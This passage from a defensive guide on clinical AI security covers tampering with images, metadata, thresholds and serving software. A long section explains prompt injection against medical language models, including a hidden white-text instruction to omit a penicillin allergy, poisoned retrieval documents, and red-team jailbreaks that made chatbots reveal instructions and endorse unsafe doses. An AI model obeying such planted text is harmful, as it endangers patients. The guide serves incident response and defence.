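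False alarms are a practical problem even for a good detector. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, the screening programme's 120,000 images a year would produce 1,200 false alarms, about 23 a week, and there might never be a real attack to detect. A flag is a better reason to compare the image with the scanner's original than to declare an incident.

Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to the training data, but it can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that it cut the success of attacks on a skin-image model by 58% and accuracy on clean images by 12%. Combining it with image filtering blocked 72% of altered inputs and reduced accuracy by 3%. These figures are weak evidence because the paper gives few details of the defence tests, and the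 only attack it describes in detail poisons training data. For models that run on phones and portable devices, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers they reviewed dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did.

### Changes that need no knowledge of the model

An attacker can often change a clinical output by editing ordinary data or settings. Researchers have measured these attacks on clinical AI far less than attacks that use adversarial noise, so the examples here are hypothetical.

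**Patient identifiers.** If someone swaps the identifiers on two scans, the model analyses each image correctly but the software attaches the result to the wrong person, so every technical check on the model passes. The anatomy may reveal the swap, because X-rays and retinal photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints. Finlayson and colleagues suggest comparing each new image with earlier ones from the same patient. The comparison would not detect adversarial noise, which leaves the anatomy intact, and it can't help on a patient's first visit.

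**Image metadata.** The header of a DICOM file records the distance between pixels, which software uses to measure lesions. A nodule 20 pixels wide measures 12 mm if the spacing is 0.6 mm. If someone changes the header to 0.3 mm, the software reports 6 mm. Most lung nodules under 8 mm are benign, as Mirsky and colleagues note, so the edit could make a worrying finding look reassuring even though the pixels are unchanged. Organs would also measure half their normal size, which an automatic check could detect.

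A check for impossible values catches only some changes of unit. A 70 kg man weighs 154 pounds, and 154 is also a believable weight in kilograms. If a prescribing tool that recommends 5 mg per kilogram read the 154 as kilograms, it would suggest 770 mg instead of 350 mg. Comparing each weight with the patient's previous one is more useful here than a fixed limit.

**Decision threshold.** Suppose someone raises the screening programme's threshold from 0.40 to 0.50. The model now flags 150 of the 180 cancers instead of 162, and its false alarms fall from 8% to 6% of healthy women. The number of missed cancers rises by only one a month, which few people would notice, but the total number of flagged women changes much sooner:

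- Before: 162 + (29,820 × 0.08) ≈ 2,548 a year, or 196 every four weeks
- After: 150 + (29,820 × 0.06) ≈ 1,939 a year, or 149 every four weeks

A four-week count of 196 typically varies by about 14 (its square root) by chance, so a fall of 47 deserves investigation within the first month. The raw scores would look the same as before, which suggests a problem with the threshold rather than the images or the model.

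**Suppressed alerts.** The model may correctly calculate that a patient is deteriorating while someone has set the messaging software to discard the warning. Staff see nothing unusual, since most patients have no alert at any given moment. The evidence is an alert that appears in the model's log but not in the log of the ward's display. Sending a scheduled test alert for a fictitious patient would reveal a general block, but not one that applies only to chosen patients.

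### Software that prepares the input and runs the model

Tampering with a preprocessing step affects every image that passes through that step. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to insert code into 320 Android applications that used ML Kit, a Google toolkit for image recognition. The code was designed to change the height, width or rotation of an image before the model received it. They succeeded with 261 applications (81.56%).

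These applications were not clinical systems, and about 90% of those using ML Kit used it for face detection. The 81.56% is the share of applications that accepted the inserted code, not the share shown to give wrong results. The paper illustrates the failure with two applications, in which face detection and separating a person from the background stopped working after the researchers changed the rotation. It proposes altering the model's scores after the calculation only as future work.

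The attacker in this study needs to persuade users to install a modified copy from an unofficial site, but doesn't need to understand the model at all. An earlier paper, *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022), attacked the models themselves by building close imitations from public ones. The attack succeeded against 71.7% of 53 applications, some of them medical. For hospitals, the lesson from both studies is to install clinical applications only from the manufacturer's official source and to run preprocessing code only if its signature is valid.

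Servers have similar weaknesses. Nvidia's Triton is widely used software that receives requests, passes them to a model and returns the answers. In *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the security company Wiz describes a chain of three vulnerabilities it found in the software. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name of a private area of memory. Triton also let users name a memory area for exchanging data without checking that the area was theirs. An outsider with no password could combine these faults to read and change the server's working data, and potentially take over the machine.

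Wiz say the possible consequences include manipulated model responses and the theft of models and of patient or other sensitive data. They reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia released the corrected version, 25.07, on 4 August. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the main flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), from Croatia's national response team, describes a later flaw, rated 9.8, that lets attackers bypass Triton's login and could allow data tampering. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) describes another login bypass, published in July and rated 6.5. Reporting on a round of fixes, heise online's *AI Tools* said there were no signs of attacks but that it was unclear how administrators could recognise a machine that had already been attacked.

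Hospitals may not know that a product contains Triton, so they need to ask the manufacturer which serving software and version it uses, and whether other machines can reach it. Updating fixes the flaw but doesn't undo anything an intruder did earlier. If an intruder may have controlled the server, the team should check its files from a separate, trusted machine, because a compromised server can return a false hash.

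### Whether an attacker needs AI at all

An intruder with write access to the image archive can usually harm patients without involving AI, for example by deleting an examination, swapping two patients' names or copying a healthy person's scan over a sick person's. They would have little reason to design adversarial noise when a false identifier might be enough, so investigators should check identifiers, headers and settings before they look for anything more exotic.

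Crude alterations are often easier to spot. Mirsky and colleagues also tested software that pasted a real tumour into a healthy scan without using a generative network. One radiologist, asked to find the fakes, identified all ten but also wrongly rejected three of ten genuine scans. The radiologist noticed unnatural borders, interrupted airways and mismatched noise. The comparison is small and covers only added tumours, and a radiologist who isn't looking for fakes would probably catch fewer. Still, it suggests that AI makes convincing alterations much easier to automate.

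The objection is weakest when the attacker has a legitimate role in supplying the image. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist whose insurer pays for surgery only if an algorithm confirms that it is needed. The dermatologist could be caught substituting another patient's photograph, and a visible forgery might not survive human review. Adding adversarial noise would change the algorithm's answer while the photograph still showed the right patient's skin. An eye doctor could attach a patch to the camera lens and alter every photograph without touching the computer system. In both cases, using AI creates an opportunity for fraud that using a human reader would not.

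### Matching traces to controls

The traces below are leads and not proof, since faulty equipment and honest mistakes can produce most of them.

| Manipulation | Access the attacker needs | Trace it may leave | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | Write access to the archive or network link, and a copy of the model or a stand-in | Pixels differ from the scanner's copy; the AI misses something obvious | Signed images; encrypted transfer |
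| Patch on a lens or in the scene | Physical access to the camera or scene | The same odd mark on many images | Equipment inspection; input checks |
| Added or removed disease | Write access to the archive, workstation or network link | Pixels differ from the scanner's copy; a repeat scan disagrees | Signed images; encrypted transfer |
| Swapped identifiers | Permission to edit patient details | Anatomy doesn't match earlier scans; an edit in the audit log | Signed headers; comparison with earlier images |
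| Altered metadata | Write access to image headers | Header disagrees with the scanner's settings; organs have impossible sizes | Signed headers; input checks |
| Changed resizing, rotation or units | Write access to preprocessing code or the data feed | Scores shift from a particular date while archived images look normal | Signed code; input checks; configuration control |
| Moved threshold | Administrator rights | The number of marks changes but raw scores don't | Configuration control, with a second person's approval |
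| Suppressed alert | Control of messaging or display software | The model's log records an alert that never arrived | Configuration control; comparison of logs; test alerts |
| Takeover of serving software | Network access to a vulnerable server | Strange requests, errors or processes, or nothing visible | Prompt updates; network separation; input checks on requests |

Encrypted transfer protects an image only while it is moving. If both ends also verified each other's identity, it would have stopped the computer that Mirsky and colleagues hid beside the scanner, but it would not stop an intruder from editing files in the archive. If the scanner adds a digital signature to each image, changes can be detected in both cases. The DICOM standard already allows such signatures, although in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen an archive that used them.

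The signature has to cover the header as well as the pixels, or an attacker can still change the patient's name or the pixel spacing. Both the radiologist's viewer and the AI server need to verify it, and the server should do so immediately before preprocessing. Staff sometimes have to correct a misspelt name, which invalidates the original signature, so the archive should keep the first version and sign the correction separately. A signature does not help if the attacker controlled the scanner before it signed the image, or put a patch in front of the lens.

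A simpler option for hospitals that can't yet sign images is to have the scanner store a hash of every image as soon as it captures it, as Finlayson and colleagues propose. According to MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Do No Harm* (2026), Renato Cuocolo described a form of extortion at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology in which attackers corrupt a few archived images and then charge the hospital to learn which ones it can trust. Stored hashes would weaken this threat if they were on a system the attackers couldn't reach, because the hospital could find the altered images itself.

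## Recognising text planted for a language model

A referral letter can pass every hash and signature check and still contain a sentence that someone wrote for the hospital's AI rather than the doctor. In prompt injection, a language model treats text or image content as an instruction, even though the model's operator did not give that instruction.

### Why the model can't keep data and instructions apart

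The note assistant's software sends the model its instructions and data together, as one sequence of tokens. It adds markers to show where each part begins, but the model processes the markers in the same way as the rest of the text and predicts its answer from the whole sequence. A conventional database program, by contrast, can send a command and a patient's surname separately, so that the computer never runs the surname as a command. Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, which helps, but this priority is a learned tendency that other text can outweigh.

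Planted instructions are harder to recognise in clinical writing because it is full of legitimate ones. A hospital may write to tell the family doctor to stop a drug before an operation, and a good summary has to include that instruction. A filter that deleted every instruction from the record would remove much of the treatment plan.

Suppose a referral letter arrives as a PDF. Someone has added a sentence in white type on the white page, asking any software that reads the letter to leave out the patient's penicillin allergy.

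1. A doctor opens the letter and sees only blank space at that point.
2. The hospital's software extracts the words, ignores their colour and stores them in the patient record.
3. Weeks later, a physician asks the note assistant for a summary, and the software puts the letter into the model's input.
4. The model follows the sentence and omits the allergy.
5. The physician asks for treatment options, and the model, working from its own summary, lists a penicillin.

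The model's weights are intact and the letter is exactly what the clinic sent, so every check described so far would pass. Planted text can also arrive in an image label, a web page or a record field. A model that accepts images can read lettering in the corner of a scan, and a web page can contain text that browsers don't display. Software often copies free-text fields, such as the reason for admission, straight into the model's input.

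Planted text can be a false statement rather than an instruction. For example, an attacker could write that a patient with allergies has none, and a model that perfectly distinguished data from instructions would still repeat it. The team should record which kind of text it found, because defences against planted instructions do not stop a model from repeating false statements.

Warning signs of planted instructions include words missing from the displayed page, sentences addressed to software, and notes that overrule earlier results without naming anyone who can confirm the change. To find these signs, the team needs the exact input that the software assembled, since the record on a clinician's screen may not show them.

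### Four entry points

| Entry point | Who could plant text there | Whose answers change | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user, a malicious browser extension, anyone who can intercept the connection | That user's, in that conversation | The message as typed and as the model received it |
| Patient record | A referring clinic, the patient, staff, a connected system | That patient's, whenever the model reads the entry | The original file, with the author and time of each entry |
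| Retrieved documents | A publisher, a library editor, an intruder with write access | Those of any patient whose question brings up the document | The passage, its version and the search log |
| Standing instructions | The developer, a server administrator, an intruder; within one session, a user | Everyone's if the stored copy changes, otherwise one session's | The history of the stored instructions and the full transcript |

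The last row covers two different events. If an intruder edits the stored instructions, every patient's answers may change until someone restores the original text. A user can also override the instructions through messages in a chat, which is a form of jailbreaking, but that effect normally ends with the session.

An attacker usually needs to gain access before planting text. Nagaraja and Bahsi model each attack on their hospital assistant as a precondition, such as a hijacked account or an intercepted connection, followed by the attack itself. The team may therefore find ordinary evidence of a break-in more easily than the planted sentence. But a referring clinic or a patient could plant text without breaking in, because the hospital already accepts their documents.

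The entry point also affects how serious the result is. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built a set of 9,697 medical test cases, including 1,226 attacks, and tried some of these cases on 13 openly available models. With no added defences, attacks in the user's message led to severe potential harm in 64–99% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks in a retrieved document led to severe potential harm in 2–64% of cases and at least moderate potential harm in 53–92%. Planted documents more often distorted an answer's framing or citations than produced a dangerous recommendation.

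These rates are rough. Each model faced only 67 attacks of the first kind and 64 of the second, and another AI model graded the answers. The grader returned an unusable verdict for about 27% of the attacks across all the tests, and the researchers counted those as harmful.

### Instructions hidden in images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, asked four general-purpose models to describe each of 18 images from patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to overlook the disease in the text of the request, in the image itself or in the preceding image. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

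| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Lettering made hard to see by its small size or faintness worked about as well as plain lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models. An instruction in the preceding image also did less damage. The study is small, and its models, which date from 2024, missed many obvious cancers even without an attack. But it describes a realistic route into the hospital, because patients often bring images from outside practices on a disc.

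Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested newer models on 100 short surgical videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when false text appeared briefly at the start of the video, and to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout. With text throughout, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 65% to 24%.

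In a further test, false labels about bleeding made models miss bleeding that was present and report bleeding that wasn't there. A label styled like ordinary device information reduced o4-mini's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80% to 50%, as much as an obvious one did. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen 2.5-VL but made o4-mini worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers sometimes included a warning that a watermark didn't fit the video, so an incident team should search stored answers for such remarks.

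### Injection into medical advice

In *JAMA Network Open*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per model, both with and without an attack:

- 12 scenarios × 3 models × 3 runs = 108 conversations with an attack and 108 without

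When the patient asked for treatment, software added a hidden instruction to the message. Some instructions tailored an unsafe recommendation to the patient's situation, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The model gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with the attack (94.4%) and 4 of 108 without it (3.7%).

When the patient next asked whether the treatment was safe, the unsafe advice still appeared in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). For opioids the rate was 50%, but models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 28% of the conversations without an attack, so the attack doesn't account for all of the bad opioid advice. The paper's figure for the most dangerous scenarios, 33 successes out of 36, also needs caution because the paper lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 conversations.

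The researchers then tried one scenario on three flagship models from 2025, using hidden code that changed the user's message in the browser. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None did so without the attack. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48% (0.025^(1/5), the lower end of a 95% interval), so the test shows that stronger models were vulnerable but not how vulnerable. It also let the attacker change the user's own message, which someone who can only plant a document cannot do.

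### Poisoned documents

For a planted document to change an answer, the search has to retrieve it and the model has to believe it:

- share of answers changed = share of questions that retrieve the document × share of those answers that it changes

Lee, Jang and Choi measured only the second part, because they put the planted document directly into the model's input. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested both parts. The researchers altered fewer than 1% of the entries in collections of medical images and reports, without knowing what users would ask. They used plausible falsehoods because models often corrected blatant ones. Performance fell by 8.78% on average across five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

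The attack had a larger effect on answers that used a poisoned entry than the average score shows. On one set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 81 with a clean store, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Under attack it scored 70–72 overall, but only 44 on the questions that retrieved a poisoned entry. Those questions may also have been harder, so the poison may not explain all of the difference.

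In one example from the paper, an altered entry appeared among the top five search results for 5% of questions. If a hospital's AI assistant answered 2,000 questions a day, such an entry would reach the model about 100 times. If the entry made one in five of those answers wrong, there would be 20 wrong answers a day, for patients with no obvious connection. The team should check whether odd answers share a source document, even if they concern different wards.

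A poisoned entry is easy to remove once found, but finding it is harder. Simple filters that looked for unusual text, unusual images or mismatched pairs made little difference to how often the search returned the altered entries. A quick read by a clinician may not catch them either. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026), medical reviewers judged 93.9% of a sample of false passages and arguments to be plausible and supportive of the wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) proposes tracing a wrong answer back to the characters in the retrieved text that caused it. This can work only if the hospital has kept the passages the model received.

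### When the model can act

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a patient, a drug and a dose, and the surrounding software carries out the request. A planted sentence can lead to an order before any clinician has read the model's output. The agent may also have wider access than the person who planted the sentence, and that person can in effect use the agent's permissions.

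If an agent can write to the record, planted text can cause it to add a false entry. That entry then becomes source material for later summaries and appears to come from a trusted source. Deleting the original letter does not remove the entry, so containment has to cover everything the agent has written or ordered since the planted text arrived.

Hospitals already use such agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. In the same survey, 72% of health industry leaders said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without the IT department's formal approval. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security and so had a commercial interest in the problem.

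Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured how much a safer design helps. The test application wrote hospital reports, including a Covid-19 diagnosis, for invented patients. In the original design, one agent had every tool and kept a single conversation across requests, so a planted instruction could make it retrieve another patient's report. Data meant for the model also passed through the user's browser, where the user could change it.

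The redesign split the work among several agents and gave each only the data and tools for its part. The server assembled the input, each agent started fresh for every request, and software blocked any tool call not on that agent's list. Another program screened the report request for known injection phrases.

Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and ran them on five small commercial models, the newest of which was the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini. Attacks that changed data in the browser succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. They did not apply to the redesign, so there were 300 trials of the original and 200 of the redesign. The success rate of attacks through retrieved documents fell from 31% to 10%, and that of attacks through record fields fell from 42% to 25%. The table groups the attacks through these two routes by what the attacker wanted.

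| Goal of the attack | Trials per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a record field | 30 | 77% | 73% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved document | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 13% | 4% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40% | 0% |

The redesign stopped the attacks that needed the agent to do something outside its job. No patient records leaked, compared with seven under the original design. But an agent whose job is to write the diagnosis needs no extra permission to change it. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its probability. Two attacks disguised as physicians' notes worked on every model under both designs.

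Kearns scored the results alone, ran each attack once per model and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes. The exact rates could change in a larger study, but they differ widely between goals, and the difference has a clear explanation. The experiment didn't cover larger models, and none of the clinical experiments described here tested the models released later in 2026.

### Red-team findings on assistants in use

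In January 2026, the security-testing company Mindgard examined the public chatbot of Doctronic, a telehealth company whose software also renews prescriptions in a pilot scheme in Utah. The testers got the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions and accept invented regulatory updates. It then described as standard a dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid, that was three times the usual level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard said it reported the problem twice that month and Doctronic's support system closed the ticket both times.

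Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the Utah system is "structurally different". It can renew only drugs that are on a list of 190 and already in the patient's records, and it checks doses against outside databases. It can't renew controlled substances such as OxyContin. He added that the manipulation affected only one user's session. Utah's AI office said it had known of this kind of risk and built in safeguards before the pilot began.

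If the safeguards work as Pavelle describes, the reply is convincing about prescriptions, because nothing the model writes can add a drug to the list. Mindgard didn't test the Utah version, so this rests largely on the company's account. The reply is less reassuring about the public chatbot, where a patient might act on the advice itself.

Mindgard also tested Heidi, an AI scribe that 1,250 doctors and front-line staff use in New Zealand's emergency departments. Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that the testers rewrote Heidi's standing instructions and it then offered diagnoses, which it wasn't meant to do. Heidi's head of security said that the company had already found and fixed the weakness, and that to exploit it a user would have to deliberately manipulate their own session. Health New Zealand called it a "minor issue" that exposed no patient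 information.

Both vendors are right that a user who misleads their own chatbot hasn't attacked anyone else. To harm another person, an attacker must get text into that person's session or record. The browser attack by Lee, Jun and colleagues and the record-field attacks by Kearns simulate ways to do this. So a hospital shouldn't dismiss a jailbreak finding until it knows who else can supply text to the same model.

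### Defences and what they miss

**Separating sources.** The software can assemble the model's input on the server, label each part with its origin and tell the model to trust some parts more than others. Kearns found that assembling the input on the server prevents anyone from altering it in the browser. Labels and warnings are less dependable because they work only if the model follows them. In tests by Lee, Jang and Choi, stronger standing instructions cut severe harm from planted documents from 8% to 2% on one model, but on another they raised severe harm from attacks in the user's message from 76% to 87%. Separating sources also can't establish whether a statement from a legitimate source is true.

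**Screening for suspicious text.** Kearns's filter rejected only two of the 20 record-field attacks, both generic commands, and missed those worded as clinical notes. It didn't examine retrieved documents. Adding a second AI model to look for malicious content didn't protect three of the four models that Clusmann and colleagues tested. Telling the models to behave ethically also failed on those three, although it cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%.

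**Restricting tools.** A list of permitted tools works even when the model has been fooled. In six of the seven tool attacks that Kearns's redesign stopped, the model still tried to make the forbidden call and the software blocked it. But a list that lets an agent order drugs doesn't check the dose. The software also needs to limit each tool's inputs, such as by allowing renewals but not changes of dose.

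**Checking outputs against the record.** Ordinary software can compare the allergies, doses and test results in a summary with the structured entries in the record, and hold the summary if they disagree. This would catch the omitted penicillin allergy if the allergy list was correct. Kearns suggests copying test values straight into the finished report so that the model can't change them, but hasn't tested the idea. Neither method helps if someone has falsified the entry in the record, or if the error is a matter of judgement, such as calling a worrying symptom minor.

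Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend that a discharge assistant draft medication changes and a clinician approve them before the list changes. This stops the agent from acting alone, but the safeguard depends on physicians noticing when an assistant has steered them. The approval screen should show the original entry beside the proposed change, because planted text may have shaped the model's summary, and a clinician who sees only that summary has nothing to check it against.

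## Testing whether clinical outputs changed and returning the model to use

A hospital that suspects tampering with weights, images or text needs to find out whether clinicians received different results from those the system should have given them, and to decide when the system is safe to use again. Restarting a server or reinstalling a model too early can destroy the evidence needed for both.

Two recent guides from the Health Sector Coordinating Council cover much of this topic. *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) covers containment, recovery and working without the AI, and *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) covers systems that a hospital buys from a supplier. Their advice is mostly about who should do what, so a hospital still has to work out its own numbers. For example, the governance guide's incident playbook template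 has a blank for the hospital to enter how large a fall in accuracy matters. The council also promised a separate recovery playbook in November 2025, in *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025), but the list of publications in its *HSCC Cyber Working Group Q2 2026 Report* (2026) did not include one.

### Preserving the evidence

The council's governance guide tells hospitals to save the model's weights, configuration and logs before they repair anything. To test the outputs, the team also needs the results that clinicians saw and the inputs, ideally in the preprocessed form the model received. Lack of storage space is seldom a good reason not to keep these, since a year of mammograms in the hypothetical screening programme takes up about 3 terabytes (30,000 women × 100 megabytes).

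It makes sense to copy the most short-lived records first, starting with memory. Servers often overwrite their logs, so someone should switch off automatic deletion straight away. Disconnecting a server from the network is usually better than turning it off, because it shuts out the intruder and keeps the memory intact. Each copy needs a hash, a note of who made it and when, and storage that the suspect accounts can't access. EU law restricts altering a system before someone has told the authorities, which is another reason to copy before repairing.

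Agents need a different kind of stop because cutting the power might leave only half of a medication change in the record. Under the governance guide, hospitals should be able to interrupt an agent partway through a series of actions, hold its pending actions for a person to review, and save its state.

If a supplier runs the model, most of the evidence is on the supplier's machines, so the hospital should specify in the contract which records it needs.

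| Record from the supplier | What the hospital can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Time, request number and patient reference for each result | Which patients received results in the suspect period |
| Version and hash of the weights and preprocessing code | Which copy to use for comparison |
| The input as the model received it | Whether someone altered the image or text on the way |
| Raw score, threshold and final output | Whether the score changed or only the threshold |
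| Confirmation that the result was delivered | Whether an alert reached the ward |
| For language models, the full assembled text, retrieved passages, standing instructions, randomness settings and tool calls | Whether planted text reached the model and what happened next |
| Updates and changes of setting, with the account that made them | Whether an authorised change explains the difference |

The governance guide advises keeping every version of a model that has been in clinical use, along with its settings and prompt templates. It also says that logs of outputs that informed clinical decisions should be kept for as long as the medical record.

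The third-party guide suggests that suppliers report a problem within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity, while the governance guide allows up to 72 hours for a compromised model. The screening programme examines about 250 women in that time. The shorter limit is better for a model that clinicians rely on from hour to hour.

### Deciding whether to suspend the model

The council's third-party guide says to suspend an AI system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it running. A simple formula helps with the comparison. Suppose that a sound model does B units of good a day compared with working without it, that a tampered model does H units of harm, and that the probability of tampering is q. Suspending the model is better if:

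- q × H > (1 − q) × B, which is the same as q > B ÷ (B + H)

If a tampered model would do nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, the break-even probability of tampering is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Nobody will know the benefit and harm exactly, but the team shouldn't wait until tampering is more likely than not.

Suspending a mammography model often does little harm, because the hospital can make up for part of the loss later. It can run the stored images through the restored model a week later and recall any woman whose cancer the radiologists seem to have missed. But if a patient is deteriorating from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a warning the next day is too late. The ward therefore needs enough nurses to check patients more often before anyone turns off a sepsis alarm.

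The benefit of the model also depends on how well staff now work without it. The governance guide warns that clinicians may lose skills after relying on AI for a long time. It recommends that hospitals assess in advance the effect of losing each system for an hour, a day, three days or a week, and test the manual procedure at least once a year. If the AI has replaced one of two readers in the screening programme, someone has to find time to read about 580 women's mammograms a week while it is out of use.

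A hospital can restrict a model's use without suspending it completely. It can hide the results while the model keeps running, which protects patients and still produces evidence. It can ask radiologists to record their own opinion before they see the AI's output. If only one function is suspect, such as treatment suggestions in a note assistant, turning that function off may be enough. The screen should clearly show whichever option the hospital chooses.

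### Replaying stored cases through a trusted copy

Comparing the system's files with signed originals is quick and sometimes sufficient. The manufacturer doesn't normally sign local settings such as the decision threshold, so the team has to compare those with the hospital's own record of approved changes. A mismatch shows that a file differs from the approved version, but not whether any patient's result changed. Even if every file matches, images or data in memory could still have been altered.

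Replay testing looks at the results themselves. The team installs a trusted copy of the whole system on a clean machine, including the preprocessing code and the approved settings, and runs stored cases through it. There are two useful comparisons:

- **With the suspect system today.** If the two systems give different results for the same input, the model, code or settings of the suspect system are still altered.
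- **With the results recorded at the time.** If the trusted copy disagrees with what the clinician saw, the patient probably received a wrong result, even if the attacker has since put the original file back.

The trusted copy has to be the same version as the suspect model, because legitimate updates also change results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations through two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography model that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The examinations included 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening that had not found them. The older version gave 90 of these the top score and the newer one 89, but 23 cancers had moved up to the top score and 24 had moved down from it. A hospital that replayed these cases through the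 wrong version would find 47 differences without any tampering, and would miss nearly all of them if it compared only the totals.

Most models that score images produce the same score whenever they run on the same input and equipment. A different type of processor may round numbers differently and change a score from 0.41237 to 0.41238. The team should measure these differences by running the trusted copy on both types of machine, and set a tolerance before it looks at the suspect results. Any difference larger than the tolerance needs an explanation, even if it doesn't move the score across the decision threshold.

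Replay can find attacks that an annual audit would miss. For example, an attacker might suppress every mark for one clinic with 600 of the programme's 30,000 women. If the model flags 90% of cancers and 8% of healthy women, it should mark about 51 women at that clinic each year. A random replay of 3,000 of the programme's cases would include about five of those 51, and the chance of including at least one is over 99%. But this works only if the replay includes the full image header and the display software, where the suppression may happen. If someone removes the clinic's name from the header to protect privacy, the replay won't trigger the suppression.

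Replaying archived cancers through the model is especially informative. If tampering has cut sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, the model now misses at least 10% of cancers that it would have marked before, as a share of all cancers. The team can replay 30 randomly chosen cancers in an afternoon, with a 96% chance of finding at least one such miss (1 − 0.9³⁰).

### What a clean replay rules out

Suppose that the team replays n randomly chosen cases and finds no differences. If the true rate of altered results is p, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

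- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n
- For n = 3,000, p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system alters fewer than about one result in 1,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would still affect 30 women a year in the screening programme. The calculation is also valid only if the sample is random, and 3,000 cases from the main hospital are very weak evidence about a clinic that uses a different scanner.

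Backdoors are the main weakness of this test. If a trigger appears in one case in 10,000, the chance that a replay of 3,000 cases includes it is:

- 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

So the test would miss the backdoor about three times in four. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger, the team would need about 30,000 cases, which is a full year of the programme's cases.

It is therefore better to replay every case from the suspect period than to take a sample. At ten seconds a case, one machine could process 30,000 cases in about three and a half days. A complete replay shows whether any of those patients' results changed, if the stored inputs are genuine. It can't show that the model is safe for future patients, because the attacker may not have used the trigger yet. Checking that the model matches the signed file gives better evidence of future safety, unless the manufacturer trained the model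 on poisoned data. In that case the trusted copy has the same backdoor and gives the same output as the suspect system in every case.

### Replaying requests to a language model

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two identical copies can write different summaries of the same record. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that this can happen even when the operator sets the randomness low. Different wording is not a sign of tampering, so the team has to compare how often each copy makes a particular kind of error.

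1. Collect stored requests with everything the model received, including the retrieved passages and standing instructions.
2. Disconnect the tools, so that the test can't place real orders or change a record.
3. Run the requests through the suspect system and the trusted copy with the same settings.
4. Check each answer for specific facts, such as allergies and doses, without knowing which system wrote it.
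5. Compare the error rates.

The number of requests depends on the size of the difference. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, the number needed from each system is approximately:

- n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in both directions (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). If the trusted copy leaves out an allergy in 1% of summaries and the suspect system does so in 5%, the team needs about 285 summaries from each. These should come from different patients, because summaries of the same record are not independent.

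A random sample of patients would almost certainly miss text planted in one patient's record. To test for this, the team can repeat the same request many times, with and without the suspect document. Suppose the model omits a penicillin allergy in 18 of 20 summaries when a referral letter is in the input, and in 1 of 20 when it isn't. If the letter had no effect, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million times, so the letter is almost certainly responsible.

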